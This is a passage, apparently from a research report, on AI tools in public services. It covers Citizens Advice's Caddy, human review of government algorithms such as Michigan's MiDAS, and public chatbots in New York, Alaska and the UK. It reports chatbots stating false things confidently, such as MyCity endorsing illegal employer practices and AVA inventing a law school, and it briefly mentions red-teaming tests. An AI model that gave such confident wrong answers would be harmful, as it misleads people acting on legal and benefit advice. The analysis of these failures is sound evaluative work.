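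Caddy's developers tested it in a randomised trial. The government's summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of the tool's drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision, and that a checked answer came back in about four minutes. Stanford Justice Innovation gives the earlier response time as ten minutes. A Sky News story carried by More Radio reports instead that the average phone call time fell from eight minutes to four. These accounts may describe the same measurement differently, so it is unclear whether the whole call became shorter or only the wait for an answer.

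Advisers with Caddy were also about twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Both findings are self-reported. Faster answers help clients who are waiting on the phone, but advisers' confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, since the Californian caseworkers were poor judges of their chatbots.

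### What an 80% approval rate can show

Stanford Justice Innovation concludes from the approval rate that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. That would follow only if supervisors approved every correct draft and rejected every wrong one.

An 80% approval rate doesn't show how accurate Caddy's drafts are or how many mistakes supervisors catch. Suppose a supervisor approves 80 of Caddy's 100 drafts. If those 80 were the only correct ones, the supervisor caught all 20 mistakes and no client received a wrong answer. But if only 70 were correct, and the supervisor approved 65 of them along with 15 of the 30 wrong ones, the supervisor missed half the mistakes and nearly one in five approved answers was wrong. Caddy could also be more accurate than the approval rate suggests, if supervisors rejected some correct drafts because they were unclear or too long.

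Unlike the Californian caseworkers, supervisors have links to the sources, and checking answers is their job. They also know the subject better. But the four minutes that a reply takes include the check. A supervisor can recognise a wrong savings limit in that time but is unlikely to find an exemption they don't remember.

Citizens Advice could count the missed mistakes by having specialists answer a random sample of the same questions without seeing Caddy's drafts, then comparing their answers with the approved ones. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) instead lists a supervisor's check of the output as one way to measure a tool's performance. It also states that i.AI tests only tools it has built, so i.AI both helped to create Caddy and measured its success.

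Supervisors may now check fewer of Caddy's answers. During the pilot, some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice began exploring this for experienced staff. It also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor. A more recent i.AI page, *Building better frontline services*, states that Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed". More than 40 local offices use the tool, and 90% of advisers approve of it. The trial tested a version in which supervisors reviewed every draft, so its results may not hold if they review only some.

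### Letters about advice already given

An adviser can check a draft more easily if it describes something the adviser did. The Money Advice Trust, a British charity, runs National Debtline, a debt advice service. After a call, clients receive a letter that sets out the advice and next steps. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) describes a project, funded by a grant from the Money and Pensions Service, to replace its automated letters with ones that AI tailors to the call.

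The charity and a technology company trained a model on call transcripts, client records and examples of good letters. In two pilots with advisers, it produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two or three minutes, according to Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*. That leaves up to 8% that needed more work. Joseph is the charity's director of strategy and transformation, so these results too come from the organisation that ran the project.

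Like Caddy's approval rate, the share of letters sent unchanged may include mistakes that advisers overlooked. But the adviser was on the call and can compare the letter with their memory of it or with the transcript. If the letter told the client to offer a creditor £50 a month when the adviser had suggested £15, the adviser could notice without researching any law. They would be less likely to notice that the letter had left out a warning they gave halfway through a long call. And if the adviser's own advice was wrong, a letter that repeated it accurately would pass the check.

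Joseph concludes that someone must always review the letters for inaccuracies and assumptions. The charity next plans to test whether the letters improve results for clients.

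## Does an official's review prevent wrong decisions?

If an adviser misses a chatbot's mistake, the office that decides the claim may still get it right, but a mistake that the deciding official misses becomes part of the decision. Many of the laws described earlier rely on officials to catch such errors, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Officials who can see the facts behind a score catch some mistakes. But in experiments, people with the final say usually did worse than an accurate AI would have alone, and they did not reliably filter out discriminatory advice.

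### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a system flags a claim as probable fraud because the claimant declared no earnings for May but an employer reported paying her £1,300 that month. The money was overdue wages from a job that ended before she claimed, and this benefit's rules don't count such wages. An official who sees only a fraud score and the two conflicting figures has no reason to disagree with the flag. To catch the error, the official needs information that the system did not use, such as a payslip or the claimant's explanation.

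The official also needs time. An office that expects staff to review 60 flagged claims in a seven-hour day allows seven minutes for each, and a call to the employer could take longer than that. The official must know the rule about overdue wages and have the authority to clear the claim, and clearing it must not count against them. If accepting a flag takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, careful officials will fall behind their colleagues.

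*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions, including that overruling the system "carries no career cost under a throughput metric". It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the output is known to be wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds conditions about the reviewer's state of mind. It defines effective reviewers as having enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An official who has the payslip but assumes that most claimants cheat could still fail the last condition.

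AI summaries can save reviewers time, but reviewers who rely on them may miss information they need. The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. Its 2025 evaluation reported that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, and that staff removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Caseworkers lose much of the time saved if they still read the whole transcript, but if they read only the summary, they cannot notice that it omits, for example, an applicant's second arrest. Neither figure measures how many applicants got a wrong decision.

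### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite a report that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

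The agency later reviewed a larger set of cases and announced the results in 2017. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

The lower figure suggests that staff prevented some false findings, but they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even when staff were involved, the agency wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people. Requiring an official to take part in every case would have ended the fully automatic findings, but many innocent claimants would probably still have faced penalties.

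### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can help governments justify systems they should not use. Of the 41 laws and policy documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

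Green first argues that people are bad at the job these policies give them. London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

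Green therefore also argues that if review does not correct a system's errors, a rule requiring review makes the system look safe without making it safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, it has to be good enough for that purpose, even when a judge makes the final decision.

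An official's review can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the leaders who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

Rather than simply remove the reviewers, he would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would need evidence that officials can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

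The best evidence against Green's first claim comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. They see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit this information. Green mentions this result as an exception.

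His argument also applies better to some tasks than others. He says that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, which is plausible when the question is whether someone will commit a crime next year. But an official can check whether £1,300 was overdue wages by looking at a payslip. Many benefit decisions depend on facts like this, although an official still has to know which fact to check.

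Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness. A claimant may want someone to hear her explanation and answer for the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the machine. Green's worry about blame remains, because the official who answers to her may have had no say in buying the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a partial remedy. In its example of an AI that assesses job applicants, the person handling an application can ignore the AI's assessment, while other staff watch for patterns of error and can switch the system off.

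Green's proposal also has a drawback, because officials make many mistakes without AI. Magesh and colleagues cite an official figure of 44% for wrong denials of food aid in the United States. If a tool would reduce such errors, claimants would continue to face them while the agency gathered evidence and sought approval. But the agency cannot know whether a tool would reduce errors until it is tested, and a trial in Colorado shows that a weaker test could easily have been misleading.

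### The Colorado trial

Colorado pays unemployment insurance to people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own or left for a good enough reason. When a worker and a former employer give different accounts, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. If a claimant says she quit because of unsafe staffing, the adjudicator might ask whether she had told her manager. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that suggested topics and drafted these questions. Adjudicators could edit the draft, delete questions or add their own.

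The claims data had to stay on the state's secure systems, so the researchers used LLaMA-3 8B, a small model they could run there. They trained it on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators. A larger model might have written better drafts.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator used the tool every other week, so the researchers could compare the same person's work with and without AI. This produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

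All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It helped adjudicators finish some simple claims sooner, but on complicated ones, editing the draft took up the time the tool saved. Adjudicators with the tool asked slightly more questions (4.3 on average, compared with 3.8), and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality.

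| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjudicator with AI or adjudicator alone** | No significant difference | 750 |
| **Adjudicator with AI or unedited AI draft** | Adjudicator with AI | 202 |
| **Unedited AI draft or questions sent in the past** | AI draft 54%, past questions 31% | 90 |
| **Adjudicator alone or questions sent in the past** | Adjudicator alone 56%, past questions 26% | 105 |

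The fourth row, where no AI was used, shows at least as large an improvement over the old files as the third row. The participants may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, and they had no backlog to clear. They may also have taken more care because they knew that researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). An agency without a control group would probably have compared the tool's drafts with its old files and credited the tool with the whole improvement, especially given the adjudicators' praise.

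Magesh and colleagues still think the model could help during a surge in claims, when agencies hire many inexperienced staff. That is plausible, but the preference for AI drafts over past questions comes from 90 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

The tool may have narrowed the differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Among drafts written without the tool, reviewers strongly preferred those of the other adjudicators, but this gap disappeared among drafts written with it. Narrower differences would matter to claimants, whose benefits should not depend on who handles the file. But the result comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by the adjudicators' own opinions of the tool, so it needs repeating.

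The trial in the second row is encouraging for human review. Adjudicators used the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, almost never discarded it completely, and improved it by editing. They were experienced, had the full claim in front of them, and worked without pressure, so they met most of the conditions for effective review. However, they were reviewing questions rather than decisions, and the trial did not check whether better questions led to more accurate decisions about benefits.

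### Do reviewers filter out discriminatory advice?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on a much larger group, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

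About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, so the warning did not make them noticeably more careful with the discriminatory one. Even when an AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

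For this reason, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow a machine) rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory advice still affected the results. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, professionals tended to favour men and also discriminated against Italians. People can reject much of an AI's advice and still be influenced by it, and a small influence on each choice can affect many applicants.

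The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, to about the same extent whether they used either AI or none. In later interviews, 13 of them said they represented their employer's point of view and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. An official in the same position might have the formal authority to reject a recommendation but not think that doing so was part of their role.

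In three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same, but also found that people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. This effect was the same for the algorithm and the expert.

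The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, and they did not follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

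These experiments define automation bias narrowly, as following an algorithm's wrong advice more than equally wrong advice from a human. Someone who followed both too readily would show no bias by this measure but would still approve wrong decisions. The earlier finding that radiologists became less accurate when an AI gave wrong suggestions does not contradict these results, because it came from a different kind of test.

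### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, to combine results measured on different scales.

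| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| **People with AI or people alone** | +0.64 |
| **People with AI or the better of the two alone** | −0.23 |
| **The same, where people were better than AI** | +0.46 |
| **The same, where AI was better than people** | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but people using AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The nonprofit caseworkers in California showed the same pattern.

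Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule an AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on fake hotel reviews and birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. This is a problem for rules on human review, since agencies often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff, which is when a reviewer is most likely to reduce accuracy.

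Results varied widely around the average, however, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Tasks where people created something, such as a text, tended to show gains, while choices between fixed options showed losses. Colorado fits this pattern only partly. Writing questions is a creative task, and the adjudicators improved on the AI's drafts, but their work was no better with the tool than without it.

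Average accuracy also counts every error equally, although one false fraud finding may do more harm than two delayed payments. Experiments may be a poor guide to daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

### What overrule rates can show

Records from working systems avoid that problem, but they are hard to interpret. From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015. In Catalonia, prison staff using RisCanvi, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, changed the result in 3.2% of cases, according to Spanish press reports from 2021.

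Officials sometimes approve whatever the computer produces, but such low figures don't prove it, because officials also seldom overrule a system that is seldom wrong. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, and officials in each correctly overrule ten.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations** | 12 | 200 |
| **Overruled** | 10 | 10 |
| **Share of errors caught** | 83% | 5% |
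| **Wrong decisions left** | 2 | 190 |

Both offices have an overrule rate of 1%, which, like Caddy's approval rate, cannot show how many errors got through.

A low rate of overruled results also does not show what officials think of a system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports a Polish government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff accepted nearly every result, but they cannot all have done so because they trusted the computer. Some may have lacked the time to challenge a result, or feared trouble with a supervisor.

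Some counsellors may have influenced the result before the computer produced it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how counsellors interviewed each person and chose from ready-made answers in the software. A counsellor who thought someone needed more help could have picked answers that led to a better profile, and the records would have shown no overruling. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, likewise concludes from the Polish case that how automated a system is depends above all on how staff use it.

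A high correction rate doesn't show that review is good either. The American judges in Green's survey often overruled recommendations, and usually made the decisions worse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for them, the time spent on each review, and close examination of individual cases. In Allegheny County, researchers could judge the staff's decisions because they knew which scores were wrong. Most agencies don't know which of their tools' outputs are wrong, but could find out by checking a sample blind, as Citizens Advice could with Caddy.

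Some European data protection guidance warns that a decision may count as fully automated if officials agree with the system too often. An agency could respond by setting a minimum overrule rate, but officials in Office A would have to reject at least 38 correct recommendations to meet a 5% minimum.

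## What happened when governments and courts launched public chatbots?

A public chatbot replies within seconds, so no official can check its answers before users see them. The organisation running it has to prevent mistakes in advance or find them afterwards. New York City, Alaska's courts and the UK government all limited their chatbots to official documents and told users to check the answers, but the chatbots still gave wrong ones. New York took its chatbot down after more than two years, while the other two were still available in mid-2026. The clearest difference is that Alaska and the UK delayed releasing theirs while they worked on the errors.

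### MyCity in New York

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two American news organisations, asked it questions an owner might ask. It replied that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The law forbids all three, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot could not give the minimum wage.

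The reporters' tests prove that the chatbot made serious errors on basic points, but not how often it did so, because the reporters chose the questions. They could also see only the answers, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had failed to find the right page or had misread it.

The site already carried a note that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of the first story, the city added a more prominent warning that called the chatbot a beta product, told people to double-check its answers through the links provided, and told them not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that the chatbot answered "Yes" when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice. The warning was fixed text on the page, and the developers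 had apparently not given it to the model that wrote the answers.

The chatbot also gave inconsistent answers. A lawyer who represents tenants asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot said no. The reporters then entered the same words twice and got two very different replies. Someone who asks a question only once cannot see this inconsistency, and testers can easily miss it if they don't repeat their questions.

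Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city's technology office defended it in a statement to Engadget, pointing to the beta label and the disclaimer and saying it had already given thousands of people accurate answers (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). By September 2024, the city had replaced GPT-3.5 with the more capable GPT-4 and added controls on the replies, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary of a council hearing (*Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). The Markup found that some answers had improved and that the chatbot seemed to accept fewer kinds of questions.

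People outside the city government could not tell how much these changes had helped. When a council member asked about the chatbot's accuracy at another hearing, a city official could not put a number on the improvement (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). The city nevertheless expanded the chatbot in March 2025 from business rules to city services in general (New York City Comptroller, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*).

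The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published that audit, *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation*, in December 2025. Auditors found that the chatbot gave inconsistent responses and could not answer basic questions about city services. They recommended red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The technology office rejected this recommendation and the six others, according to the audit's summary.

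The city took the chatbot down after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office facing a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had read the news reports about the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice.

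### AVA in Alaska

The Alaska courts' chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), covers a much narrower subject. It answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The courts wanted it to help people as their self-help staff do on the phone. They worked with LawDroid, a legal technology company, and had a grant from the National Center for State Courts. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team expected to finish in three months. AVA launched in January 2026, after well over a year of work.

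One reason for the delay was that the chatbot invented information. The developers had told the model to use only the court's own material, but when testers asked where to find legal help, it suggested contacting the alumni of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Models can still draw on what they learned in training after a developer tells them to rely on particular documents, so such an instruction makes inventions rarer without ruling them out.

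The team wrote 91 questions to look for such errors. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the reply, and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then adjusted the system. Many of the questions in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) are specific to Alaska, such as whether an heir can lease out a dead parent's fishing permit. Others, including "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me," test whether AVA recognises something it should not handle alone.

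Court lawyers then turned the court's guidance into vetted pairs of questions and answers, and AVA began asking for details when a question was too vague, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. For example, if someone asked whether they needed to go to court, it would ask about the type of probate and the value of the estate. The developers also removed expressions of sympathy because test users had already received enough condolences and wanted an answer.

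Checking 91 replies by hand after every change took too long, so the team cut the list of questions. It was cut to 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, but the list published by Court Leader has 16. The team kept some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some that people were likely to ask often.

A short list like this can show whether an old error has come back after an update, but it is much worse at finding new ones. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the test questions were typical, it would pass all 16 questions 44% of the time and all 91 less than 1%. LawDroid expects to have to update the model regularly as old versions disappear, but the shorter list leaves out domestic violence, theft and requests for representation, so passing it doesn't show whether AVA still handles those well.

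The court system also lowered its aims. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, told NBC News that a chatbot for people dealing with an estate needed to be "100% accurate". She no longer thought AVA could do what the self-help staff do, because some of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

The Alaska Court System's help page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, lists what AVA cannot do, including telling people what to do in their case, reviewing their forms and answering questions about other states. It tells users to check every answer against the court web pages that AVA links to. A user who checked the answer about the law school would find no mention of the school on the linked page. The links would be less useful for catching an omission, such as an exception explained on a different page.

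The court keeps transcripts of the conversations and, according to the help page, may invite an outside organisation to audit them and publish the results. Neither that page nor NBC News gives a figure for AVA's accuracy.

### GOV.UK Chat, from question to answer

The UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, covers far more subjects than AVA. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built it to answer questions about anything in the site's guidance, from passports to pensions. The chatbot is available only in the GOV.UK phone app.

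*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, includes a question in which someone with a pension of £33,000 asks whether they must return their "heating payment". They mean the winter fuel payment, which people may have to repay if their total taxable income is above £35,000. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *DSIT*, its official record of the tool, describe how the chatbot handles such a question.

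1. Before anyone asks anything, the developers filter the website. They remove documents that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages in the 2025 version. Software then splits the pages into short passages, following their headings.
2. When a question arrives, the system searches it for patterns that look like email addresses, phone numbers or card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. It also blocks inappropriate requests. A pension of £33,000 matches none of these patterns.
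3. A language model classifies the question as, for instance, a greeting, a request for advice or something that GOV.UK can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.
4. The system searches for passages with a similar meaning, so "heating payment" can match guidance on the winter fuel payment. It ranks the results partly by document type, to favour current and authoritative pages.
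5. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafts a reply from those passages. Its instructions are to use only GOV.UK guidance and cite the pages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
6. A model checks the draft's language, tone and quality, and looks for anything that amounts to advice. The system withholds drafts that fail.
7. The user sees the reply with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

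The chatbot began its answer to the pension question by telling the person they did not need to give the payment back. That is true if the pension is their only income, but not if, for example, £4,000 in rental income takes them over the £35,000 threshold. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking whether their income was above the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

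The search had evidently found the right page, so the error came from a fact the person had not mentioned. A clarifying question about other income would have solved the problem. The check for advice also failed to block the reply, although the reply applied a rule to one person's circumstances and told them the result, which is close to how American lawyers define legal advice.

No member of staff reads a reply before the user does. In its answer on human review in the official record, the Government Digital Service describes users checking the linked pages themselves.

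### Two pilots and a 90% score

The developers of GOV.UK Chat built their first prototype in July 2023 but did not open the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app until 2026. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots in between. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions through a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions through the app over four weeks. All 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response failed.

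In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. The developers then added clarifying questions, and the chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

Measured accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, which the developers attribute to their own changes and to better models. Subject experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards that GOV.UK sets for its published content, so an answer that dealt with only part of a question could fail even if everything in it was true.

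If the 90% applies only to questions the chatbot answered, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none. The published score does not separate harmless gaps from mistakes that could cost someone money. The 9 might include both an answer that left out a useful link and one that wrongly told someone they owed no tax.

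The newest models gave better answers but were slower, so the average reply took 10.7 seconds. Users were more satisfied when the researchers simulated faster replies. The developers could show each reply as the model writes it, but they would first have to redesign the final check, which currently takes place before the user sees anything.

The chatbot was released to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it performed at the same level as in the second pilot. At 90% accuracy, up to 1,500 of 15,000 answers could fall short in some way.

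In its announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promised "clear, reliable answers". But one of the three introductory screens shown to first-time users warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The August 2026 post also says that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected, but it gives no new accuracy figure.

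### What independent testers found

Two outside groups published tests of GOV.UK Chat around the launch. LITRG asked common tax questions in May 2026, and Which?, a British consumer organisation, tried questions its readers often ask.

| Question | Reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Must I file a tax return for £5,000 of bank interest?** | Below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors may require one | Correct and thorough |
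| **Is capital gains tax due if someone gives a house to their sister?** | No | Wrong, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value |
| **Must I repay my heating payment if my pension is £33,000?** | No, but check your total income | Misleading for anyone with other income |
| **How do I reduce inheritance tax?** | Refused three times, and again after rewording | No error, but no help |
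| **How does tax on rental income work?** | Correct thresholds and deadline | Left out the choice between a £1,000 allowance and actual expenses |

The mistake about the house could be expensive, because someone who believed it might give the house away and learn about the tax only when the bill came. It is also hard for a lay person to catch, because many people would expect no tax when no money changes hands.

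LITRG thought its results suggested accuracy below 90%, but it gave no figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. The two findings can both be right, because the official score covers every topic and questions about tax may be harder than questions about renewing a passport. The chatbot also has less information on difficult tax points because it does not use the detailed manuals of HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes. Tax was among the subjects early users asked about most, so the official score may overstate the accuracy many of them get. Separate scores for each topic would show whether it does.

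The refusals on inheritance tax show a drawback of limiting a chatbot's scope. The chatbot avoided giving advice, but someone who gets no advice after four attempts may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that has no such limit. GOV.UK Chat does not translate its answers, because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. This limit seems well judged, since most people who needed a translation could not check it.

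### Why did the outcomes differ?

| | MyCity | AVA | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Business rules, later all city services | Probate in Alaska | All GOV.UK guidance, but no advice |
| **Tests before general release** | No accuracy figure given | 91 questions over several rounds | Two pilots with 26,508 questions |
| **Checks after release** | User feedback | Transcripts and a short question list | Automated monitoring, with staff reviewing flagged answers |
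| **Response to early errors** | Kept online while making changes | Launch delayed by about a year | Limited pilots until 2026 |
| **Status** | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Available in May 2026 | Available in August 2026 |

The most plausible explanation is that the UK was willing to hold its chatbot back. New York and the UK both had working chatbots in 2023. Nearly 70% of people who tried the UK prototype found it useful, but the tests revealed problems with accuracy, and the developers spent more than two years working on them before general release. The app pilot also had a fixed end date, after which users lost access, so the government could have withdrawn it without an embarrassing announcement if the results had been poor. New York also called its chatbot a beta, but opened it to everyone and set no end date.

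Measurement probably mattered as well. The UK developers tested each change against set criteria and abandoned those that did not help. New York changed the model, the warnings and the permitted questions, yet seven months after the first reports, its official could not tell the council how much the answers had improved. Without that figure, the city had no sound basis to decide whether to widen the chatbot's scope or shut it down.

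Scope only partly explains how the three chatbots performed. GOV.UK Chat covers the most subjects, and AVA invented a law school even though it was restricted to probate. A narrow scope mainly makes testing easier, since 91 questions can cover a good part of probate but only a tiny part of GOV.UK. AVA's developers could correct individual answers, whereas the UK team had to find improvements that worked across tens of thousands of pages.

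Much of the difference may instead come from better models. MyCity began with GPT-3.5, while the other two launched more than two years later with newer technology. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, went from 70% accuracy with GPT-3.5 to 90% with GPT-4 in its developers' tests, and reached 99% after they improved the search and had people with legal knowledge review the answers. Better models are unlikely to explain all of the difference, because MyCity had also moved to GPT-4 and city auditors still found its answers unreliable in 2025.

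Three cases are too few to separate these causes, because the services differed in their models, subjects, budgets and politics. Whether a chatbot stays online is a poor measure of its quality. MyCity might have stayed online if the city had had a budget surplus, and AVA and GOV.UK Chat had been open to the public for less than a year when these accounts appeared. Reporters in New York were looking for failures, while the UK government was scoring its own product, so their results are not comparable. None of the testers measured how many users followed a wrong answer or how much harm this caused them.

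### An audit of real conversations

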